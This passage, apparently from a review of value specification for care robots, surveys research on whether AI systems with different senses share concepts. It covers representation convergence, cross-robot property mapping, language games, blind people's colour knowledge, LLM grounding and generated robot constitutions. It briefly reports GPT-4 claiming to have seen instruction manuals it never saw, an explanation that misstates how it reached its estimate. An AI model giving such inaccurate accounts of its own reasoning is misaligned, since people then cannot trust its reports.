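To illustrate this with the four objects, suppose the text model now pairs the spoon with the fork, which gives a perfect score. We then add a blue mug, a white teacup, a plastic fork and a steel spoon. The image model groups cups by colour and cutlery by material, so the white mug's nearest neighbour is now the white teacup. The text model groups objects by name, so in that model it is the blue mug. The nearest neighbours differ for every other object too, so the score falls to 0. If k doubles along with the collection, the white mug's two neighbours are the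 white teacup and the blue mug in both models, and the score is 1 again. Both models separate cups from cutlery throughout, but they arrange the cups differently.

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries and looked for their neighbours in larger collections. With 15 million items, the agreement between an image model and a text model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when ten neighbours were compared, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when only the nearest was compared. An agreement of 0.008 means the models share about one neighbour for every twelve or thirteen queries. That is still about 12,000 times the chance level, because two random sets of ten from 15 million items rarely overlap. (The paper gives a factor of about 800, which would fit a collection of one million.) Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance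 isn't enough to show convergence.

Two networks can partly agree on ten items even out of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues compared two text models, or two image models, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Some of these pairs were closely related, such as a smaller and a larger version of the same text model, so this was a fairly easy test, but the difference from 0.008 is still too large to dismiss.

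Agreement between image and text models held steady when k was always 1% of the collection. A neighbourhood of that size contains 150,000 of the 15 million items, so it corresponds to a broad category. Koepke and colleagues therefore interpret the "local" agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration as agreement on broad categories, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%. Similarly, in a collection of a million items, the trend for better text models to agree more with image models disappears at ten neighbours but returns at 1%. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also finds fairly stable agreement when k grows in proportion to the collection, though its largest collection has only 1,024 items.

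### Overlapping Umwelten

Agreement between text and image models may be limited because captions leave out details. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, using generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Different text models arranged the images within a class very similarly (agreement of 0.94 to 0.98), and image models were also similar to one another. Text and image models therefore each organise the details consistently, but in different ways. Koepke and colleagues, borrowing von Uexküll's term, describe the models as having overlapping Umwelten, with broad categories in the overlap.

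The apparent size of the difference depends on what one measures. The table gives agreement between image models and text models as a share of agreement between image models.

| What the measure compares | Share |
|---|---|
| Main directions in which the images vary (CKA) | 83–92% |
| Order of distances between all images | 51–58% |
| Order of distances between images of one class | 77–85% |
| Order of distances between class averages | about 84% |

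The third row doesn't fit well with Koepke and colleagues' claim that the gap is largest for the finest structure. Relative to the agreement between image models, image and text models agreed about as well within a class as they did on class averages. The low figure in the second row doesn't directly measure agreement within classes. With a thousand classes, only about one pair of images in a thousand comes from the same class, so that row mostly compares images from different classes, such as a particular dog with a particular teapot. The collapse of the neighbour score is better evidence of disagreement about details. When captions describe each image at length, the disagreement within a category seems to be moderate.

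Even long captions could also be missing something, because the language model that wrote them may leave out the same things in its fifth paragraph as in its first. Koepke and colleagues propose testing this more directly by checking whether a program can reconstruct an image from its description without loss.

### Replies in defence of convergence

In the original paper, Huh and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They predicted that missing information would limit agreement, found that longer captions raised it, and claimed only a trend towards convergence, so a low score today doesn't refute them. A better test is whether the trend has continued. Koepke and colleagues examined 55 text models, including recent ones, and found that the trend partly continues when ability is measured by everyday language understanding and text prediction, but that agreement with the image models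 levels off when ability is measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. They didn't scale up image and text models together, which might give a different result.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers defenders of the hypothesis a theorem about networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another. If two kinds of input depict the same world, and the pairs of views used in training connect the same states of that world, then the best solutions for both are the same except for a rotation. On this account, text models would agree only partly with image models because the text models' training pairs don't meet this condition. The paper also reports that choosing better pairs raised agreement above that of text models with 70 billion parameters. This supports a conditional form of the hypothesis, in which convergence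 depends on how a system is trained as well as on its size. A care robot's designers could therefore choose training pairs that bring its concepts closer to ours, but better pairs can't supply information its sensors don't record, such as an itch that doesn't show up in thermal images.

Results from other kinds of input are mixed. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) finds evidence that systems that learn to predict the same environment converge, within limits set by their architecture. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compared image models with models of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. As the EEG models grew, their raw agreement with one image model rose, but so did the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was nearly always above chance, but the margin was no greater for larger models.

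Two systems whose concepts don't match at first may still learn quickly to translate between them. Huh and colleagues cite research on children who were born blind and later gained sight. They say such a child couldn't immediately match the look of a shape to its feel, but could easily learn to after some experience of seeing. They take this as support for a structure common to both senses. A robot that gets a new sensor might likewise need only a little experience using the old and new sensors together to learn to match their readings, at least for shapes.

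The disagreement is partly about what is worth studying. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, who co-proposed the hypothesis, says that finding what models have in common explains more than studying how they differ. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave* who has advised three of the hypothesis's four authors, thinks they are wrong. The differences matter more to someone writing a value specification, because they are where a robot could misunderstand an instruction.

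### Similar structure, different reference

*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that even perfect scores on these measures wouldn't determine what any internal state refers to, because the measures compare how two systems arrange items relative to one another. In the corridor example, the mirror-image map fitted the structure as well as the intended one but sent the agent to the wrong end.

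With paired data, a translator could find and correct this mistake. But people made the pairs in these tests, already knowing which caption went with which image. The measures rest on the assumption that the two items in a pair refer to the same thing.

The paper connects this to a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor posed. Dogs may reliably cause a certain state in a system, but a horse in poor light may cause it too. Correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state means "dog" and the horse caused it in error, or means "dog, or horse in poor light" and there was no error. One response is that a state's meaning depends on its function, that is, on what the rest of the system uses it for. In animals, evolution can supply such functions. In Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, learning from success and failure can too, which would allow artificial systems to have states with definite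 meanings.

If this is right, two robots could have the same internal state for a restless patient, but it might represent pain in a robot that learned to relieve pain and a risk of falling in one that learned to keep patients in bed. Comparing the two networks would not reveal the difference, but observing what each robot does when the state occurs might. The paper therefore suggests examining what role internal states play in particular tasks.

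*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy to argue that human practice, under physical constraints, connects vision and language. People decide what to photograph and how to caption it, so models of images and text may agree partly because both learned from human choices. Those choices would have much less influence on a robot that learned from its own thermal and force readings. Huh and colleagues themselves noted in 2024 that robotics had not yet shown the same convergence as vision and language.

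### Where "gentle" ends

These tests compared photographs, video, sound and EEG recordings with one another or with text. They did not cover values, so any conclusion about value specifications is an inference. Image and text models agree on broad distinctions like those between a person and a bed, or a knife and a spoon. If a robot's sensors can detect such objects, a few examples may be enough to teach it what "knife" means.

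"Gentle" and "too close" are harder, because their boundaries lie within a category. Gentle and rough turns are both ways of turning a patient, and "too close" divides a continuous range of distances. Fine agreement collapses in large collections, which suggests that systems with different inputs may arrange such cases differently. The results within ImageNet classes suggest that the disagreement need not be severe if both systems get detailed information about each case.

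But two systems can agree perfectly on the arrangement and still draw a concept's boundary in different places. Suppose the nurse and the robot both order ten touches by force, from 1 to 10 newtons, and represent them at equal intervals. Every measure in this section would give them a perfect score. If the nurse calls touches of up to 3 newtons gentle and the robot calls touches of up to 6 newtons gentle, they still disagree about the touches of 4, 5 and 6 newtons.

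Some disagreements of the first kind may be predictable. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, found that image and text models agreed up to twice as well on images that different image models represented similarly. Designers could compare several models trained on the same robot's sensor data and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The warning would be weak, since disagreement among three image models correlated at only 0.21 to 0.43 with how far a fourth departed from their consensus. It also wouldn't help with the ten touches, because the models could all share the same wrong boundary. Labelled examples of a caress and a slap wouldn't help either, since the nurse and the robot already agree about those. The nurse would have to label touches between 3 and 6 newtons, without knowing in advance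 that they disagreed there.

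## Building shared concepts through joint interaction

The nurse and the robot could look for such disagreements by examining touches together and comparing which ones each counts as gentle. Researchers have tried this approach with robots and simulated agents. The agents attend to the same thing at the same time, and each learns how the other's categories relate to its own. Neither needs access to the other's sensors, as long as both know they are responding to the same object. A shared object can also break ties, as the bell did in the mirror-image corridor.

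### Conceptual spaces

Kira (2009), in *Mapping Grounded Object Properties across Perceptually Heterogeneous Embodiments*, worked with two robots that had different cameras and described what each had learned as a *conceptual space*, an idea from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. A conceptual space has dimensions, such as hue or loudness. Dimensions that an observer can't perceive separately, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour, form a *domain*. A *property* is a region within one domain, so "blue" is a region of colour space. A *concept* combines regions from several domains, as "blue recycling bin" combines a colour with a shape and a size.

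Gärdenfors calls a property natural if its region meets certain conditions. One is convexity, which means that anything between two members is also a member. If touches of 1 and 3 newtons are gentle, for example, a touch of 2 newtons must be gentle too.

In this framework, two robots can represent the same property with regions that differ in shape or lie in different domains. One robot might measure an object's width with a camera and another with a laser. The robots then have to find out which regions correspond.

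### Matching colours between two cameras

Kira's robots were the same model, but one had a cheap web camera and the other had a camcorder. He drove them around a laboratory and selected 225 images of brown, black, blue, grey and white objects, of which he used 150 for training. The robots received groups of examples but no colour words. Each robot represented a property as a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of up to three bell-shaped clusters:

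P(x | p) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + w₂N(x; μ₂, Σ₂) + w₃N(x; μ₃, Σ₃)

Here x is a colour reading, p is the property, and each cluster N has a centre μ, a spread Σ and a weight w. An object's membership in a property runs from 0 to 1 and falls with distance from the nearest cluster.

The web-camera robot correctly identified the colour of 80.8% of the test images using its own clusters, and the camcorder robot 79.7%. When Kira gave each robot the other's clusters, accuracy fell to 19.2% and 21.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five colours. Both robots had learned from the same objects and used the same red-green-blue coordinates, but the camcorder produced duller colours.

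To match the properties, Kira selected images in which both robots saw the same object, though not always from the same angle. He then built a *confusion matrix*, a table with one row for each of robot A's properties and one column for each of robot B's. The entry for properties j and k is

C(j, k) = average of min(s_A(i, j), s_B(i, k)) / s_A(i, j)

where s_A(i, j) is the membership that robot A gives object i in property j. The average covers only the objects for which j is robot A's strongest property. A value near 1 means that whenever A is confident of j, B is about as confident of k.

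Suppose the care robot sorts surfaces by their thermal images into t₁ and t₂. A second robot has a thermometer in its fingertip and sorts surfaces into c₁ and c₂. They examine three objects together and arrive at these invented memberships:

| Object | t₁ | t₂ | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-water bottle | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Cup of tea | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Ice pack | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

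The bottle and the tea belong mainly to t₁. For t₁ and c₂, the bottle gives 0.64/0.8 = 0.8 and the tea gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the entry is 0.9. The other entries follow in the same way:

| | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| t₂ | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The highest value in each row matches t₁ with c₂ and t₂ with c₁. The robots now agree on which surfaces are warm, although neither has a word for warmth and their sensors work differently.

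Kira's real matrix, with colour names added for the reader, looked like this. The web-camera robot used red-green-blue coordinates, and the camcorder robot used hue, saturation and brightness.

| Web camera \ Camcorder | Brown | Black | Blue | Grey | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | **0.48** | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Black | 0.00 | **0.49** | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Blue | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.60** | 0.08 | 0.00 |
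| Grey | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.16 | **0.29** | 0.09 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.31 | **0.43** |

All five matches are correct, but white came fairly close to matching grey, because some of the grey objects were pale and some of the white ones were dirty. When Kira combined this matrix with the one from the camcorder robot's side, the entry for white and white was 0.27, compared with 0.04 for white and grey.

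### Properties that only one robot could sense

In *Inter-Robot Transfer Learning for Perceptual Classification*, Kira (2010) used such mappings to pass knowledge from one robot to another. An Amigobot with a wireless camera and a Pioneer robot with a web camera learned to recognise 34 objects, including whiteboards, crates and trash cans. Each robot first converted its sensor readings into memberships in properties, such as "blue" or a particular texture. It then trained a *classifier*, a program that uses these memberships to decide whether an object is, for instance, a crate.

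Before the Amigobot had trained on any examples of its own, it used classifiers from the Pioneer to find 74.0% of the images that showed a given object, and 73.7% of its identifications were correct. When it trained on five examples without the Pioneer's classifiers, those figures were 53.8% and 37.2%. Classifiers trained on raw sensor readings also transferred, but only when both robots used the same colour coordinates. When the coordinates differed, the Amigobot did worse with the transferred classifiers than it would have done without them.

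The Pioneer also had a laser range finder, which let it detect four properties that the Amigobot could not: round, flat, small and large. Kira treated these as missing values in the classifiers. The Amigobot could therefore recognise a whiteboard by its colour and texture, but the procedure did not teach it what "flat" meant. This is enough for recognising whiteboards, but it would not help the care robot understand an itch.

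The mapping was also less reliable than before. Only eight of the Amigobot's ten properties were matched correctly, because some textures tended to occur together on the same objects. When Kira steered the robots to face the same objects and collected 64 joint views, only five of the ten matches were correct. He matched each property to the highest value in its row of the matrix without setting a minimum, so a property gets a match even if it has no true counterpart. If a nurse and a robot visited only patients whose pain came with a fever, the matrix could match her "in pain" with the robot's "hot".

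Two robots' properties can also overlap partially. Kira's dissertation, *Communication and Alignment of Grounded Symbolic Knowledge among Heterogeneous Robots* (2010), measures the mismatch with the *variation of information*, H(A | B) + H(B | A), where H(A | B) is the uncertainty, in bits, about one robot's label A given the other's label B. The sum is zero if each robot's label determines the other's. Suppose one robot distinguishes two equally common colours and the other lumps them together. The first robot's label determines the second's, but the second's leaves one bit of uncertainty about the first's, so the sum is 1. Kira merged pairs of properties to create mismatches and found that transfer got worse as the measure rose. Two robots could therefore estimate before a transfer how much of it is likely to be useful.

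### Language games

Kira's robots learned their categories separately and matched them afterwards. In *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, Steels and Belpaeme (2005) let communication shape the categories as they formed. Their simulations used populations of ten agents and realistic data from 1,269 colour chips.

In a *discrimination game*, an agent sees four colour chips, one of which is the topic. It succeeds if the category that best fits the topic doesn't also cover any of the other chips. If it fails, it creates a new category centred on the topic or stretches an existing one. Successful categories grow stronger, and unused ones slowly fade.

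A *guessing game* adds a second agent:

1. Both agents see the same four chips, but only the speaker knows the topic.
2. The speaker finds a category that singles out the topic and says the word most strongly linked to it. If it has no word, it invents one.
3. The hearer looks up the word and points to the chip that fits its own category best.
4. The speaker indicates whether the hearer was right and, if not, points to the topic.
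5. Both agents adjust. After a success, each raises the strength of the link it used by 0.1 and weakens competing links by 0.1. After a failure, each lowers the strength of the link by 0.1, and the hearer adapts its category to the topic.

A hearer that doesn't know the word waits for the speaker to point to the chip, then links the word to a category that picks out that chip. Speakers reuse words that communicate successfully, which makes those words more likely to succeed again, until one word dominates.

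Steels and Belpaeme asked whether agents need to communicate to end up with the same categories. They measured how far apart the agents' categories were, with 0 meaning identical.

| Games played | Within a population | Between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination only | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
| Discrimination and guessing | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |

Agents that only played discrimination games became nearly perfect at telling chips apart, but they used different categories from one another. The chips had no natural clusters, which made agreement harder, so Steels and Belpaeme also ran tests on colours from photographs of landscapes and towns. On these colours, a standard clustering method produced about half as much variation as on evenly spread colours, but still a good deal. With guessing games, agents in the same population ended up with almost the same categories and understood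 one another up to 90% of the time.

These results show that identical senses and surroundings don't guarantee shared concepts. They don't show that language games can create shared concepts between agents with different bodies, because all the agents had exactly the same perception. In *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, a commentary on the article, Jameson objects that the procedure leaves out much of the variation among people. In another commentary, David Bimler points to people with colour deficiencies, who know that red and green are opposites but place them next to each other when ordering coloured samples by similarity. They must have learned the contrast from how other people talk, and the guessing game has no way to convey such relations between categories.

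The game also gives agents more help than children usually get. According to *Learning Color Words Is Slow* (2005), the game models fast learning, whereas children take a long time to learn colour words. The commentary favours *cross-situational learning*, in which a learner hears a word on many occasions and works out what those occasions have in common. This could suit a nurse who talks while she works but has no time to play guessing games.

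### When one agent hears and the other sees

The Lingodroids are mobile robots that invent words for places. In 2013, Scott Heath and colleagues paired two that mapped their surroundings differently, one with a camera and the other with a laser scanner. Their maps had little in common, but the robots developed consistent vocabularies by meeting in various places and agreeing on a name for each. Places suit this method well, because two robots that meet are in the same place whatever sensors they have.

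Kira warned that communication would be much harder between robots whose senses don't overlap, such as one that only hears and one that only sees. Pitzer and Mihai (2025), in *You See, I Hear*, tested this case with simulated agents. A sender hears a sound an object makes, such as a dog's bark, and sends a string of 0s and 1s. A receiver looks at several pictures, may send a reply, and eventually chooses a picture. Both are rewarded if the picture matches the sound. These pairs learned to communicate, though slightly less accurately than pairs in which both agents heard.

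One dataset in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2026) had six shapes, from circles to hexagons, each with its own artificial sound. The table shows the accuracy the paper reports for different message lengths.

| Length of message | Sender hears, receiver sees | Both hear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 34% | 36% |
| 5 bits | 70% | 87% |
| 10 bits | 81% | 82% |
| 50 bits | 85% | 87% |

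Five bits allow 32 different messages, more than enough for six classes, but the mixed pair needed longer messages to come close to the other pair. Even then, the sender and receiver didn't use the messages in quite the same way. The sender's messages still reflected the pitch of the sound, which a receiver that only sees pictures can't perceive. So a message can identify the same object for both agents while carrying a distinction that only one of them can make.

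Pitzer and Mihai then gave the sender a new partner that also heard but had trained with another agent. Accuracy was 9.2%, no better than guessing. After 15 rounds of training together it rose to 75.4%, while accuracy with the original partner fell from 82.5% to 77.7%. After 100 rounds, accuracy was 84.2% with the new partner and 71.2% with the original. Sharing a sense therefore didn't help until the two agents had trained together, and adapting to the new partner made the sender somewhat harder for the old one to understand. Something similar might happen to a care robot that moved to another ward.

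Communication may also help an agent with fewer senses to sort objects. In *Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence* (2021), simulated agents exchange signs for objects they can see, hear and touch. Exchanging signs improved one agent's categories more when it had only one of these senses than when it had all three. A robot could likewise sort patients better with a nurse's help, but it might still need her sign for any difference its own sensors miss.

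### Agreeing without a reward

All the agents in Pitzer and Mihai's games learned from a common score, and nobody has such a score for comfort. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, do without one. Two agents look at slightly different crops of the same photograph, and each processes its crop with its own fixed image model. The speaker proposes a caption, which is a string of initially meaningless tokens. The listener compares it with its own caption and accepts it with probability

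r = min(1, P(what the listener sees | proposed caption) / P(what the listener sees | own caption))

If the proposed caption makes the listener's view a quarter as likely as the listener's own caption does, the listener accepts the proposal one time in four. The listener then trains on whichever caption it kept, and the agents swap roles.

Ochiai and colleagues tested three pairs of image models. They measured similarity as the correlation between the distances that the two models assign to pairs of photographs, and accuracy as how often an agent picked the right photograph out of ten from its partner's caption.

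| Pair | Similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical models | 1.00 | 75.5% |
| A larger and a smaller model of the same type | 0.42 | 62.0% |
| Two models of different types | 0.07 | 35.5% |

Even the least similar pair did much better than the 10% expected by chance. But as the models became less alike, the agents shared fewer captions. The moderately different pair shared 39% fewer than the identical pair, though each caption was about as specific. The very different pair shared far fewer, and these covered broad, mixed groups of images. Their captions also matched one agent's arrangement of the images better than the other's. These results come from only three runs per pair and one collection of photographs. Both agents also received ordinary images, so a nurse and a system with a thermal camera might have less common input from which to form shared concepts.

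How well agents build shared concepts depends heavily on how the listener decides what to accept. When Ochiai and colleagues made the agents of the moderately different pair accept every proposal, their captions still had a similar structure, but they used only 3.5 different captions on average instead of 90.8, and accuracy fell to 15.8%. The agents agreed mainly because they had almost stopped making distinctions. Accepting everything also led to poor accuracy in the 2021 study. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agents that accepted every sign scored about 0.2 for the accuracy of their categories, compared with 0.87 for agents that rejected every sign.

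### Success with the wrong concept

Agents can also communicate well using concepts that people would not recognise. *How Agents See Things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) showed this with a game in which a sender sees two photographs and tells a receiver which one it means. As the agents learned to play, their internal representations of the images became almost perfectly aligned with each other, but didn't capture what kinds of object the photographs showed. Agents trained on photographs could even play successfully with images of random noise, because any difference between two images was enough to win if both agents could detect it.

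A nurse who played such a game with the care robot might say "comfortable" and ask which of two patients she meant. If comfortable patients usually have smooth blankets, the robot could answer correctly for weeks by looking for creases. Steels and Belpaeme describe a similar confusion, in which some agents take a word to mean "bright" and others take it to mean "yellow". Both meanings survive as long as the brightest object is usually the yellow one, and the difference shows up only when the agents encounter a bright blue object. To reveal the care robot's mistake in the same way, the nurse would have to deliberately include a patient who is in pain under a smooth blanket.

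### Fairness and consent

Every method above needs both agents to observe the same scene and know that they do. Most also need separate objects that an agent can point to or otherwise pick out. A shared signal of success helps, but Kira's robots and Ochiai and colleagues' agents managed without one. Gentleness meets these conditions fairly well. A touch is a short event that a patient feels and a force sensor registers, and the patient can immediately say whether it was gentle.

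Whether a patient consented depends on a whole episode, so the shared scene would have to include what the nurse asked, what the patient understood and how he replied. A nurse and a robot could go through recordings of such episodes, and clear refusals would be good examples. But suppose two patients both nod when the nurse offers to wash them, one because he wants a wash and the other because he is afraid to annoy her. If the recordings are alike, the robot can't learn the difference from them, however many rounds it plays. The success signal is also less reliable than in the colour game, where the speaker knows which chip it meant, because a nurse can be wrong about whether a patient consented. Asking the patient is better, though one who was afraid to refuse the wash may also be afraid to say so.

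Fairness is a relation between several people, and it is hard to point to because each example fits several ideas of it. Suppose a nurse has an hour for three patients with equal needs and gives each of them 20 minutes. This is fair if fairness means equal time, and also if it means time in proportion to need. If the third patient needed twice as much care as each of the others, equal time would still mean 20 minutes each, but time in proportion to need would mean 15, 15 and 30. The nurse could point to a rota that showed both minutes and needs, but someone would first have to decide that need belongs on the rota, and other people might want it to show who had waited longest or who had missed a turn the day before.

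Language games also let both sides change their concepts. This is harmless for colours, where any shared convention will do, and separate populations in Steels and Belpaeme's simulations did settle on different ones. It is a problem for specifying values, because the nurse's idea of gentleness might drift towards whatever the robot's force sensor can easily detect. Designers could partly prevent this by letting only the robot adjust, but the game would then fail more often where its sensors can't detect the distinctions she makes. The robot would also still learn the concept of whoever plays the game. If a ward's staff had come to treat silence as consent, a robot that learned from them could win every round by doing the same. Patients might disagree, so they would have to play too.

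## Specifying values in words

Playing a game for every concept would take a long time. People usually tell one another what they want, and a care robot's designers could likewise give it written rules. But a rule works only if the robot has the concepts that the rule's words express, and the robot may lack the senses through which people formed those concepts. People born blind offer some evidence on whether language can make up for a missing sense, because they hear and talk about colour all their lives.

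### Colour without sight

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat it while believing that "yellow" was a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested what blind people know about how animals look. They asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, they calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' shares.

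| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Blind individuals with sighted group | Sighted individuals with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The last column is an index that rises when sighted people use fewer words for their piles and agree on them more. Blind people did worst on colour, which sighted people described in a word or two. They should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim, Elli and Bedny conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. This inference works for shape and texture but not for colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

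The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. But 55% of blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales. 75% of sighted participants said that sharks have skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot and 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe.

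Inference from kind is less helpful with details. Blind and sighted people both ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* similarly reports that blind people used gestures less often than sighted people to represent animals, but just as often to represent objects they could handle.

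Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked whether blind people understand how colour works, as distinct from which colours things have. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to give an object's usual colour, but both groups thought that two bananas were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. The groups also drew similar conclusions about invented objects. Barratt, in a summary for the British Psychological Society, notes that they could only have based these conclusions on the object's category. Yazzolino, Aheimer and colleagues, from the same laboratory, put similar questions to 20 blind and 20 sighted adults.

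In a later study from this group, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various manufactured objects have. Some objects, such as a fairy tale book, are colourful for a purpose, and others, such as an instruction manual, are not. Blind individuals' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted individuals. GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of either group at about 0.5. Its answer about the manual included the explanation "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it had never seen one. Its stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of how it arrived at its estimates.

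These results count against Locke, but they concern what people know about colour in general. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, describes a blind person who wants to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. That person may know that red is closer to orange than to green and still need someone else to look at the clothes. Likewise, a care robot could explain why a patient shouldn't lie on a fresh wound but be unable to tell whether this patient is doing so.

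People can also know a fact and give it little weight. Kim, Elli and Bedny mention earlier research in which blind people took colour into account less than sighted people did when judging how similar common objects were, even when they could name the objects' colours correctly. Similarly, a robot could learn from text that patients dislike being cold and still give this too little weight when it has to choose between keeping a patient warm and letting them sleep.

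### What text leaves out

Blind people still have touch, hearing and a human body. A language model trained only on text has none of these, so it is a harder test of what words can convey. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by four models. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and about 3,500 participants.

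Seven of the rating scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or large the thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through a given sense, including sensations from inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with a given body part. For "flower", for example, people rated how much they experience it by smelling and by moving the torso. The models received much the same instructions.

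The models' ratings correlated with the human averages at more than 0.5 on most of the seven general scales, but the correlations were significantly weaker on the sensory and motor scales. Since people also disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's less closely than another person's ratings did. The table counts the cases in which they found no credible evidence that the model's match was worse.

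| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 had successes on the sensory and motor scales, while the other three models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, had none outside the general scales. GPT-4's ratings for touch, sight, and hand and arm movements resembled an individual's ratings more than another person's did.

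Xu and colleagues also compared how people and models arrange words relative to one another, such as whether "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses". The two OpenAI models did almost as well on the sensory scales as on the general ones, but much worse on the motor scales. Google's models did about equally badly on the sensory and motor scales. The models were therefore more consistently weak on movement than on the senses. Xu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people seldom describe how they move. That would be a problem for a robot's rules, because "hold", "press" and "support" are all words about movement.

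GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. To see whether this helped, the researchers measured how closely each scale was related to sight in the human ratings. Ease of imagining something was closely related to sight, for instance, while taste was hardly related. The models trained on images had improved most on the scales related to sight. The relation to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between the OpenAI models and 26% between the Google models. This suggests that training on images helps, and that some of the benefit extends to touch, perhaps because pictures show texture. But the evidence comes from only 18 scales and two pairs of models that surely differ in more than images, so the improvement may have other causes.

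All four models are now old, but *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large and consistent difference between people and 21 more recent models. It repeated two experiments in which people list the properties that a word brings to mind. For abstract words, people's lists include sensations, feelings and social situations as well as definitions, and the models' lists drew on such experience differently. The results show that models still differed from people in 2026, but not how much models have improved since GPT-4, because listing properties is a different test from rating words on a scale. Abstract words matter most here, since they include "consent" and "fairness".

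The same paper also reports finding internal features related to sensation, inner states and social life in Google's Gemma models. Models may therefore contain more of this information than their answers show. Different associations also need not lead to different conduct. A robot that never associates "privacy" with feeling embarrassed could still knock before entering a room.

### Robot constitutions

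In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics into a machine because the laws "are in English". Language models have removed that obstacle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, by Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a way to produce large numbers of English rules for robots.

The process starts with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken from videos recorded by one-armed robots and by people wearing head cameras. A model that handles images and text suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator adds it. The first model then invents situations a robot might face there, with good and bad instructions for each. Cutting up the table with the chainsaw might be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler. The model also writes rules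 against the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

This produces thousands of rules, many of them redundant. A merging program checks them one at a time and keeps a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict. A language model then amends the rules by generating a case in which following a rule would be a mistake and adding wording to deal with it. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which might stop it from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law allows harm that prevents greater harm. Designers can repeat this amendment step as often as they like.

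Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. Some questions come with pictures, and others derive from injury reports by American emergency departments or from ethical dilemmas, including many from science fiction. The score is the share of answers that match people's judgements. In a second, "adversary" version, the researchers prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution, so that correct answers had to come from the rules.

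| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 merged rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
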